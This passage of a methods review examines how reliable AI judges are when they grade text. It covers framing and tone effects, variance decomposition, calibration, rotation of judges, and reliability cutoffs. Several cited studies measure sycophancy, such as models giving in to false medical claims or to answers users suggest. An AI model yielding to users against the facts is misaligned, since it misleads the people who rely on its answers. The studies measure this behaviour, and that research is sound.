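This kind of error is different from a shift in severity. If half the counselors gave a summary and a judge inverted the rule every time, its pass rate would still be 50%, but every verdict would be wrong. The obvious remedy is to rewrite the criterion as an affirmative sentence.

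Han and Kim argue that when a model gives different verdicts on equivalent criteria, one of the verdicts must be wrong. But Claude drafted all the criteria, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. At least one pair doesn't seem fully equivalent. The affirmative version requires the counselor to ask about the client's situation before giving advice, and the negated version forbids giving advice without asking first. A counselor who asks nothing and gives no advice complies with the negated version but arguably not with the affirmative one. Han and Kim's use of Claude doesn't appear to explain the language gap, which was larger when they left out the two Claude judges.

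The problem may also be smaller for stronger judges. Han and Kim ran Claude Opus 5.5 for reference, with reasoning on. It gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated versions in 3.5% of the constructed cases in Korean and none in English.

When Han and Kim asked judges for a one-sentence reason before each verdict, agreement between them rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rubrics and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. An instruction about explanations can therefore have a considerable effect by itself, which is relevant to the rude requests in the politeness study.

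Other changes to a prompt have had less effect. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, used Qwen3.5-397B to judge whether a chatbot ended up agreeing with a controversial claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. When they changed the output format and told the judge to give its evidence and reasons before the verdict, it returned the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%). By comparison, pairs of different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of a similar sample.

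The new prompt did not change the tone, so this is evidence only about format and the order of reasoning. Nogueira and colleagues did not rerun the original prompt as a baseline, so the 24 changed verdicts could all be due to chance, or the rewording could have caused most of them.

### The tone of the judged text

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes the usual concern about an answer's tone, which is that judges may reward polite or empathic answers over blunt ones with the same facts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) treats emotional tone and assertiveness as separate biases, which is sensible because an answer can be confident without being emotional.

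The largest recent effect comes from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They used 150 questions with two correct answers each, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The researchers counted how often the judge's choice changed after one answer was rewritten, then subtracted how often it changed when they simply repeated the original prompt:

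| Judge | Changed verdicts per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 |

The same judges changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance when the two answers swapped places, so a judge that resists position effects may still be sensitive to tone.

The study also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. A typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone, and these models tended to mark emotional answers down. If the judges in the table did the same, nearly all their changed verdicts came from the half of the prompts where the better answer had the new tone, and the rate of changed verdicts in that half was about twice the figure shown.

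It is less clear that tone alone was responsible. One angry rewrite includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", which a judge that has to consider helpfulness could reasonably count against it. The original answers also differed mainly in clarity, which the rewriting may have reduced. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so much seems to depend on the particular rewrite. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the same answers could show whether the rewrites changed more than the tone.

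In *Inside the Unfair Judge* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), human checkers did confirm that the rewrites left the answers' quality unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The negative versions lowered its scores by an average of 0.07 points, and the positive versions raised them by about 0.17. But the positive versions only added a few neutral, scholarly terms, a much gentler change than making an answer angry. The judge was also old and small, and scoring answers separately is a different task from choosing between two. Any of these differences could explain the contrast with the pairwise results.

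Informal writing can have a larger effect on single scores. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote 60 answers with grammatical errors, in informal language, or in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to grade only the content and explicitly not to penalize style. These are the average deductions for the 20 essays, on a ten-point scale:

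| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Scores for mathematics and programming barely moved. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast to the subjectivity of essay marking. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, but rewriting an argument informally can make it less precise. The mathematics scores were also close to the maximum under every style, which would hide small differences in severity.

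## Framing variance compared with other sources of error

A team with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on more framings, judges, test items or repeated calls. Studies that measure several of these sources of error together mostly find that, on average, the choice of judge matters far more than the wording of the prompt. But an average over judges can hide large framing effects in individual judges, and most of these studies varied only the judge's instructions.

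### Three judges on a safety benchmark

Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error* analyzes AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. MLCommons, the organization behind the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work. Four chatbots responded to 36 prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three judges rated each answer as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions, with eight repeated calls.

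Messing reports each source's share of the variance in the benchmark's average score, not in single verdicts. Chance variation is large for single verdicts, but averaging thousands of them nearly removes it, so it makes up less than 0.5% of the total. The last column below is my own calculation of what each source would contribute if a team used only one judge and one prompt, on a scale where the full design's variance is 100.

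| Source | Share, full design | Contribution with one judge and one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 131 |
| Item, within a hazard category | 20.8% | 21 |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | 50 |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | 186 |
| Prompt wording | Under 0.5% | Under 2.5 |

The two columns differ because averaging shrinks some sources of error more than others. The full design divides the judge variance by three, the number of judges, and the prompt-by-judge variance by 15, the number of prompt-judge combinations. The calculation assumes that Messing's shares describe the full design. That seems right, because under this assumption three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by about 48% compared with one of each, and Messing's D-study projects 49%.

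Prompt wording has almost no average effect across judges here because a wording that makes one judge stricter makes another more lenient. These shifts don't cancel out for a team with only one judge, so its choice of wording may add more error than the judge's overall severity, even though the published share of variance for wording is close to zero.

The D-study also shows that returns diminish quickly. Using three prompts and three judges costs nine times as much as using one of each. The full design costs 120 times as much but reduces the standard error by only another 5%.

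The judge component and its two interactions together account for 73% of the variance. Three judges are a small sample, but the share stays between 68% and 83% when Messing leaves out any one of them.

Prompt wording mattered about as much as the choice of judge in Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Messing estimated how much a developer could inflate a model's rating by submitting 27 versions and publishing only the best result. With one judge and one prompt in place of human voters, the gain was 56 Elo points. Averaging over five prompts reduced it to 46 points, as did averaging over three judges. Doing both reduced it to 32.

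### Twelve judges marking essays

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The audit covers 2,377 essays, the 977 Brazilian ones and 1,400 in English, and its 110,571 calls cost about $460. The 219-point spread in severity on the Brazilian essays comes from this audit, as do these variance components:

| Source | Variance | Share | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
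| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated call | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judge × topic | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |

The judge accounts for 17% of the variance in single scores on the essays, compared with 43.8% on the safety benchmark. The judge's share is much larger if the team wants to measure the average of a group rather than score individual essays. If one randomly chosen judge marked all 977 essays once, the judge's severity would, by my calculation, account for about 96% of the variance in the average score.

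Sunkavalli also tested whether rewording the rubric would change which judges were most severe. With the Portuguese rubric, the two orderings of 11 judges had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89, meaning about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places. With the English rubric, the correlation was 0.56, and about 12 pairs swapped.

The English result is less alarming than it looks. On the first set of English essays, the average scores of nine of the eleven judges differed by at most 7% of the score range, so small changes could easily reorder them. The most and least severe judges on that set still differed by 26% of the range after the rewording, compared with 33% before.

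A bigger change to the task had bigger effects. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, judges' severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. The direction depended on the judge, so a severity correction estimated with one rubric may not work with another.

### Correcting severity and monitoring for changes

These are the five shifts in severity that Sunkavalli found between model versions, on the 1,000-point scale. A positive number means that the newer version is more lenient:

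| Change of version | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study.

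The usual remedy for severity is calibration on anchor essays, which already have human scores. The team has the judge mark these essays, calculates the judge's average difference from the human scores, and subtracts it from later scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, the typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A method that also adjusted the spread of the scores reduced the error to 154.

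Most of the possible improvement came from the first few dozen anchors, and a large error remained. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, calibration on 100 essays reduced wrong failures from 56% of all essays to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%. A single correction also can't fix severity that varies with essay quality, and on two of the four English sets, all eleven judges were harsher on better essays.

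For monitoring, Sunkavalli had the old and new versions of a judge mark the same 20 essays and ran a paired t-test on the differences. Because both versions mark the same essays, differences in essay quality don't affect the comparison. The test would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably would take about 100 essays. Sunkavalli added the calibration and monitoring tests after the registered study, so they are exploratory. A team could use the same test before changing a judge's framing, although it would detect only a shift in the average mark.

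### Rotating judges across items

Using several judges removes more error than repeating calls to one, but running every judge on every item multiplies the cost. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, prove that a simple rotation avoids most of this problem. (This is a different Zhu from the one who studied short science answers.)

Suppose three judges score 0.8 points above, 0.1 above and 0.9 below their panel's average. If each one scores 30 of a chatbot's 90 answers, the total bias relative to the panel is 30 × (0.8 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 0. Each answer needs only one call, so this takes no more calls than using one judge.

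The proof compares rotation with other ways to use the same number of calls. Let K be the number of judges in the panel and N the total number of calls. The variance σ²(g) measures how much a chatbot's answers to the same question vary in quality, σ²(j) is the variance of the judges' severity, and σ²(e) is the residual variance. The table omits differences between questions because they add the same amount to every row. The last column shows how often the top-ranked of five models differed from the full panel's choice on MT-Bench, with five calls per question.

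| Method | Variance of the average | Different winner |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | σ²(j) + [σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / N | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | [σ²(j) + σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / N | 33% |
| Every judge scores every answer | [K × σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / N | 27% |
| Rotation | [σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / N | 20% |

Having every judge score every answer also cancels the differences in severity, but it takes K calls per answer and so covers fewer answers. Subtracting the last row from any other leaves a variance, which can't be negative, so rotation is never worse. This is exact when every judge gets the same number of answers, and otherwise any leftover bias is very small. The questions need to be in random order, or one judge might get all the math questions.

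With a single judge, severity made up more than 94% of the variance in the average. On a second benchmark, which tests mental health support, a single judge disagreed with the panel about the winner 20% of the time, while the three other methods always agreed with the panel.

Rotation does not remove bias that all the judges share, because the panel's average is the standard of comparison. It also works poorly for comparing individual responses, because each score still includes the full severity of the judge who gave it.

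The same arithmetic should apply to framings, though Zhu and colleagues did not test them. With three judges and three framings, a team should rotate through all nine combinations. If the team changed judge and framing together at each step, Judge 1 would always get the same framing, and the interactions between judges and framings would not cancel.

### Small averages with large interactions

On the safety benchmark, prompts have little overall effect, but their effect varies by judge. The same pattern appears in a very different task. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate aspects of teaching from transcripts of American elementary-school math lessons. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned, squared the differences, and split the variation in these squared errors by source.

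The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variation and the type of prompt for 2%. But the interaction among model, prompt and lesson accounted for 14%, and the interaction among model, rating task and lesson for 19%. A prompt that helps a model on one lesson could therefore hurt it on another, so looking for the best prompt overall would achieve little.

With only three types of prompt, the 2% estimate for the prompt share is very uncertain (95% interval 0% to 58%). The shares also describe variation in errors, not in scores, so if all the models were equally wrong about every lesson, none of the components would show it.

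An interaction can even reverse the direction of an effect. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how often five open models accepted false medical claims from users. They crossed the user's role, the evidence for the claim, its timing, and whether the prompt contained the correct answer, for a total of 1.2 million trials. These are the percentages of trials in which the models gave in:

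| Timing of the false claim | No evidence | One fake source | Several fake sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| After the model's answer | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Both combined | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Fake evidence made a claim more persuasive when it came with the question and less persuasive when it came later. Someone who saw only the combined row would conclude that fake evidence slightly helps models resist false claims. The later-turn trials include only cases where the model first answered correctly, so the two conditions don't cover exactly the same questions. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge could show the same kind of reversal.

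### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The percentage of variance due to framing can change even when the framing effect doesn't. The example below uses the invented components from the earlier one-judge G study and adds a second judge that reacts to the framings in the same way but scores either one or two points lower on average. The variance of the two judges' averages is 0.5 if they are one point apart and 2 if they are two points apart.

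| Component | One judge | Second judge 1 point lower | Second judge 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge | – | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Framing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Response × framing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| Framing's share | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

A typical framing still moves the average score by 0.22 points in every column. Its share falls only because the total variance has grown. A researcher could make almost any framing effect look negligible by adding a very severe judge or a few terrible responses. The variance components, in squared points, are much safer to compare across studies that use the same scale.

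One bad prompt can have the opposite effect. Messing also analyzed MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, and found that the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance in the average. That analysis left out a fifth prompt because many responses to it were cut off, since it didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share to 70%.

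The shares also depend on what the judge has to measure. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models the same earnings-call transcripts and the same prompts for 13 measures. On average, differences between transcripts made up 34% of the variance, differences between models 33%, and the interaction, which includes the residual, 32%. But with the same models and transcripts, the transcript share was 74% for sentiment and only 4% for a count of specific details such as names and dates.

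### Small wording effects and large speaker effects

Messing found that prompt wording accounted for a tiny share of the variance, while in *DialDefer* adding a speaker changed some judges' verdicts dramatically. Much of this difference is explained by what each study varied. Messing designed the prompts to be interchangeable, with the same rubric, content and answer format. *DialDefer* added new information by including a speaker, and its speaker version also changed the question slightly.

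Averaging can also make a speaker effect look small. GPT-4o's deference scores ranged from −53 to +58 across domains but averaged close to zero.

The units matter too. Suppose that adding a speaker raises a judge's endorsement rate from 42.5% to 57.5%, which is about the size of the average shift for Gemma 3 12B. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict is then 0.25, and the difference between the two framings contributes 0.075² = 0.0056, or about 2% of it. So a 15-point shift that would ruin many evaluations can look trivial as a share of the variance in single verdicts. (In a benchmark average, which is what Messing analyzed, a shift of this size would be very visible.)

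Some mentions of a speaker have little effect. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models with 21 ways for a user to suggest an answer to a factual question. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made almost no difference, with accuracy varying by at most 0.02 among those versions. The strongest framing, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", reduced accuracy by 0.29 when X was wrong. The next strongest attributed the answer to an unnamed expert and reduced accuracy by 0.16.

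I am cautious about the "we" result because the prompt already states what "we" think. A model that repeats X may just be answering the question as written.

### The closest designs to a full crossing

No published study seems to cross speaker framing, order and tone in one model. The closest G study of a judging task is *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026). Lin had eleven open models rate 189 interviews on a standard depression questionnaire, and crossed the models with five instructions, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript, with and without the interviewer's words.

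| Source | Share of variance in single scores |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model × answer format | 15.8% |
| Person interviewed | 10.5% |
| Person × model | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Model × instruction | 4.2% |
| Transcript version | 0% |

The instruction affected the model's ratings almost as much as the person being rated did, but some of the instructions changed the task. One was to treat any symptom that the interview didn't cover as absent, which reduced the median share of people who screened positive by 27 percentage points. Asking the model to rate as an experienced psychiatrist, which is closer to a pure change of wording, changed a median of 7% of the screening decisions.

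Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed 20%. The reversal alters only the presentation, and it had a larger effect than the psychiatrist's role.

The transcript version had no general effect on scores, but it changed who scored highest. When Lin had every model select the same number of people, adding the interviewer's words changed the decision for a median of 17% of them.

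With a single model, instruction, format and transcript version, Φ was 0.11. Averaging over all the models, instructions, formats and versions raised Φ to 0.55 and Eρ² to 0.85, so the combined ratings ranked people much more reliably than they measured each person's level of depression. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and gave no reasoning before answering, so stronger judges may do considerably better.

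Other studies cover different parts of the design:

| Study | Conditions varied | Missing from a full study of framing in judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | Model, instruction, answer format, transcript version | Speaker attribution, order of answers, tone |
| Ping and colleagues | User's role, evidence, timing, access to the correct answer | Tone, a judging task |
| *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* | Prompt, answer order, repeated call | Speaker, tone |
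| *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* | Answer order, strictness of the instructions | Speaker, tone |
| Zhang and Li | Judge, tone, paraphrase | Speaker, order |
| Seo and colleagues | Eight aspects of a user's claim, one at a time | Combinations of framings, a judging task |

There is already some evidence that these conditions interact. In one experiment, *Second-Order Response Laws* added a clause to the prompt that favored the answer in a particular position. Qwen3.6 27B's position preference and use of ties both moved in the predicted direction, but Gemma 4 31B did not show the full pattern. A study that varied only the order of the answers could not have detected this difference.

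Cost is probably not the main reason nobody has run the full crossing. The 43,200-call design proposed earlier would cost about $180 at Sunkavalli's average price per call, although the most capable models would cost more.

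## Setting reliability thresholds before deployment

A team should decide how good a judge has to be before it sees the final test results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a threshold that the judge happens to meet. The right threshold depends on what the team will do with the scores:

| Decision | Quantity to set a limit on | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses | Generalizability coefficient, Eρ² | Several framings of each response |
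| Choosing between two chatbots | Minimum detectable difference | The same questions for both chatbots |
| Passing or failing a response | Share of correct decisions | Gold labels |

A severe judge, for example, can be good enough for ranking responses but not for passing or failing them.

### The customary cutoffs

Many researchers consider a reliability of 0.70 acceptable and cite the psychologist Jum Nunnally as their authority. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, went back to Nunnally's 1978 textbook and found different recommendations for different purposes:

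| Reliability | Purpose in Nunnally's textbook | Standard error, as a share of the scores' standard deviation | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Early stages of research | 0.55 | 18% |
| 0.80 | Basic research on correlations and group averages | 0.45 | 15% |
| 0.90 | Minimum for important decisions about individuals | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.95 | Desirable level for such decisions | 0.22 | 7% |

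The last two columns follow from the reliability itself. The last one assumes that quality and errors both have normal distributions.

Nunnally accepted a reliability of 0.70 only in early research, to save time and effort. But Lance and colleagues found 40 articles that cited Nunnally's book for this cutoff, and 26 of them applied it to ordinary basic or applied research. Only four applied it to early research or the development of a new scale.

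The higher cutoffs are also poorly justified. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, found no convincing basis for requiring 0.70 or 0.80 when comparing groups, because a larger sample can make up for an unreliable measure. In one example, an experiment with 388 participants and a reliability of 0.10 has the same chance of detecting the effect as one with 42 participants and a perfectly reliable measure. For decisions about individuals, *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to treat a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 as proof of precision, since precision depends on the standard error.

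Ellis proposes basing the target on cost instead. For a fixed budget, the most efficient reliability is 1 minus measurement's share of the total cost, so a test that takes 10 minutes of a one-hour experiment should have a reliability of about 0.83. If AI judging makes up 5% of an evaluation's cost, the target would be 0.95. But the formula relies on Spearman–Brown, so it applies to adding framings, not to repeating calls with one framing.

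Another approach starts from how much error the decision can tolerate. Brennan describes an error-tolerance ratio, devised by Michael Kane, which divides the standard error by the tolerance. Kane points out that a standard error of one ounce is smaller than a bathroom scale needs but far too large for weighing tissue samples in a laboratory. In the earlier one-judge example, the standard error was 0.55 points for one call. If the company can tolerate errors of about half a point, the ratio is 1.1, which is too high. Averaging over four framings lowers the ratio to 0.55.

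### Does low reliability make a judge unfit?

The 0.7 cutoff has already reached AI judging. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, a 2026 conference paper, Choi, Park and colleagues gave seven judges an original prompt and three lightly altered versions of it, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They treated the four versions as four test items that measure the same responses. For each version:

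P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α × (θ − β(k))])

Here θ is the quality of the response, β(k) is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score above or below that boundary, and α measures how sharply that version of the prompt separates good responses from bad ones.

From the fitted model, Choi and colleagues calculate a marginal reliability:

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average estimation error variance)

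They consider values above 0.7 acceptable, citing a 1975 article by Nunnally, and take a low value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They measure sensitivity to the prompt separately.

Zhu objects that this ratio, like Eρ² and Φ, also depends on how much the responses differ in quality.

Zhu's main evidence is that internal consistency was almost the same for a judge's verdicts (0.522) as for error-free ones (0.523). Zhu also ran simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses differed from one another, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In two other simulations, the coefficient was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate and 0.457 for one with a 20% error rate, because the responses the second judge evaluated were more varied.

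These simulations concern a different coefficient from the one that Choi and colleagues use, so they don't refute the 0.7 cutoff directly. Choi and colleagues wrote before Zhu's paper appeared in September 2026, but their own results support the objection:

- All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. GPT-4o scored 0.48 on this criterion and at least 0.90 on all four criteria for news summaries. Seven judges failing on the same criterion suggests a problem with the criterion or the replies, such as nearly all of them being understandable.
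- When GPT-4o rated how natural the replies sounded, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The same model would be unfit to judge in one case and excellent in the other.

Choi and colleagues recommend trying a different rating scale when reliability is low, which fits poorly with the idea that the model lacks a fundamental capability.

Their method is better justified when it compares judges on the same responses. When rating the helpfulness of chatbot answers, GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.84 and GPT-4o mini had 0.67. The spread of the responses can't explain that gap because both judges scored the same ones. But the more reliable judge is not necessarily more accurate. Zhu notes that errors a judge repeats within a response can raise internal consistency.

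High reliability isn't enough to approve a judge either. When rating AI-generated images, the seven judges in Choi and colleagues' study had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. The judges were also far more sensitive to small prompt changes when rating images than when rating text. I would therefore look for the cause when reliability falls below 0.7, but I wouldn't use that threshold as a pass-fail test.

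### Dependability at a pass mark

Generalizability theory has a version of Φ for pass–fail decisions, which people can easily mistake for the share of correct decisions. If λ is the pass mark:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(response) + (mean − λ)²] / [σ²(response) + (mean − λ)² + absolute error variance]

In the one-judge example, the response variance is 0.60, the absolute error variance is 0.30 and the mean score is 3.0. With a pass mark of 3.0, Φ(λ) is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, the same as the ordinary Φ. Raising the pass mark to 4.0 increases Φ(λ) to 1.60/1.90 = 0.84, because most responses are then further from the mark.

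The share of correct decisions differs from both figures. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the judge decides correctly about 80% of the time at the pass mark of 3.0, where Φ(λ) is 0.67. A decision counts as correct here if it matches the one the response's average score over all framings would give, so any bias common to all framings would make the real accuracy lower.

Zhu compared Φ(λ) with actual accuracy on the science answers, where the correct verdicts were certain:

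| Pass mark, out of 10 | Correct decisions | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

A team that required a Φ(λ) of 0.80 would reject a perfect judge at all of these pass marks. The main reason is that the calculation treats the ten checklist lines as a sample from a larger set of possible lines, so it counts the choice of lines as error. That is appropriate for an exam board that will write new questions next year, but a company that will keep the same checklist wants to know whether the judge applies those ten lines correctly.

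The Livingston–Lewis method, which estimates the accuracy of pass–fail decisions from a single set of scores, has the same problem. At a pass mark of 5, it estimated 81% accuracy for the judge's scores and 78% for the error-free ones. Zhu suggests calculating any such coefficient on the gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If the two values are similar, the coefficient provides little information about the judge.

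A pass–fail decision is therefore hard to make without gold labels. The test should also count failed calls. Zhu's 92.8% accuracy covers only the 180 responses for which the judge returned usable output. Counting the other 30 as errors would reduce it to 79.5%.

### A response near the pass mark

In the one-judge example, suppose that the pass mark is 3.0 and a response would average 3.3 over all framings and calls, so it should pass. The company scores it once, under a randomly chosen framing. The standard error is √0.30 = 0.55 points, so the response's average is 0.3/0.55 = 0.55 standard errors above the mark. If the errors are normal, the response fails about 29% of the time.

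With four framings and one call for each, the error variance falls to 0.30/4 = 0.075 and the response fails about 14% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other responses, and for four calls under one framing:

| Average over all framings | Fails: one framing, one call | Fails: one framing, four calls | Fails: four framings, one call each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 43% | 42% | 36% |
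| 3.3 | 29% | 26% | 14% |
| 3.6 | 14% | 10% | 1% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Making four calls under one framing barely improves the result for the response at 3.3. These figures are approximate because they assume continuous scores, whereas a single call on a five-point scale returns a whole number.

The 29% is also an average over framings. If the company always uses the same framing, a response whose score that framing happens to lower will fail on most calls.

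Adding framings is not a practical way to settle the closest cases. Reducing the failure rate for the response at 3.3 to 5% would take about nine framings, and a response at 3.1 would need about 80. It is better to have a person review scores near the pass mark. With four framings, the standard error is 0.27 points. If the judge automatically passes only responses that score above 3.45, one that deserves to fail has at most a 5% chance of passing automatically. The same 5% limit applies to wrongly failing a response if the judge automatically fails only those that score below 2.55.

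The drawback is the amount of human work. If the average response is at the pass mark, as in this example, about 42% of responses fall between the two limits. The share would be much smaller for a chatbot whose answers are nearly all good.

### Using the lower confidence limit

So far, the variance components have been treated as known, but a team has to estimate them, often from very few framings. Zhu simulated 200 studies of a judge whose scores never vary when the wording stays the same. Each study had 210 responses and three wordings. The true Φ for one wording was about 0.85, but the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

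Suppose a team requires a Φ of at least 0.80 and compares its estimate directly with that figure. Under Zhu's assumptions, and with normally distributed wording effects, a team using three wordings would reject this good judge about 24% of the time and approve a worse judge, with a true Φ of 0.70, about 44% of the time.

The team can guard against this by requiring the lower confidence limit, rather than the estimate, to exceed 0.80. The worse judge's chance of approval then falls to about 3%. But the good judge's chance is only about 7%, because three wordings are too few to show that it is good. This table gives the lower limit (one-sided, 95%) when the estimate is exactly right at 0.85:

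| Wordings tested | Lower limit for Φ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.80 |

Few teams will want to test 50 wordings. Teams can instead list the framings they will use in deployment, test all of them and allow no others. Framing is then a fixed facet, so the approval covers only the listed framings, but a few hundred responses are enough to measure the shift between any two of them.

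Checking a requirement for rankings takes fewer framings. Even with only the four framings in the one-judge example, the interval for the interaction gives an Eρ² between about 0.69 and 0.72, if the other components are correct.

### Detecting a difference between two chatbots

When a company compares chatbots, it needs to know how large a difference in their average scores has to be before it is unlikely to be noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) calculates this minimum detectable difference from the variance components. Let s stand for the system (the chatbot with its settings), q for the question, j for the judge and e for the residual, with n(q) questions, n(j) judges and n(c) calls for each combination:

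error variance = σ²(sq)/n(q) + σ²(sj)/n(j) + σ²(sqj)/[n(q) × n(j)] + σ²(e)/[n(q) × n(j) × n(c)]

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Hard questions and severe judges affect both systems equally, so their general effects cancel out. But a judge may particularly like one system's style. This system-by-judge interaction, σ²(sj), shrinks only when the company adds judges. With one judge, it therefore sets a ceiling on reliability that no number of questions can raise:

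highest possible Eρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

Anand estimated these quantities for questions from three public benchmarks and one set chosen to separate systems well. The scores run from 0 to 5.

| Questions | Detectable difference, 30 questions and one judge | Highest Eρ² with one judge, nine-judge panel | Highest Eρ² with one judge, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
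| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Chosen set | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The nine-judge panel includes an old model, a deliberately weak model, and a duplicate model. Dropping these three raises every ceiling, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret unless the team states which judges it covers. The chosen set has the largest detectable difference partly because the systems' scores on it are more spread out.

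Published improvements are often smaller than these differences. Anand converted 60 of them to the same scale and found a median of 0.28 points. The fairest comparison is for 17 improvements on MT-Bench, which had a median of 0.17 and were all below 0.54, the smallest difference detectable with the benchmark's full 80 questions.

The improvements may still be real. The estimate of 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel and a generic rubric, and both probably make it too high for a good current set-up. On matched data, switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for an Eρ² of 0.80 from 18 to 3.

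In another respect, the formula sets the minimum too low, because a true difference equal to the "minimum detectable" one would reach statistical significance only about half the time. To set a minimum that it would detect 80% of the time, a company should replace 1.96 with about 2.8, which raises the MT-Bench figure from 0.63 to 0.90.

Asking the judge to choose between two answers, instead of scoring them separately, nearly removes the system-by-judge interaction. In a smaller test of 11 systems, Anand found a single-judge ceiling of 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the 7.0-point median of 53 published win-rate improvements. Even when the judge saw each pair in both orders, the minimum detectable difference for one judge was 9.8 points on 805 questions.

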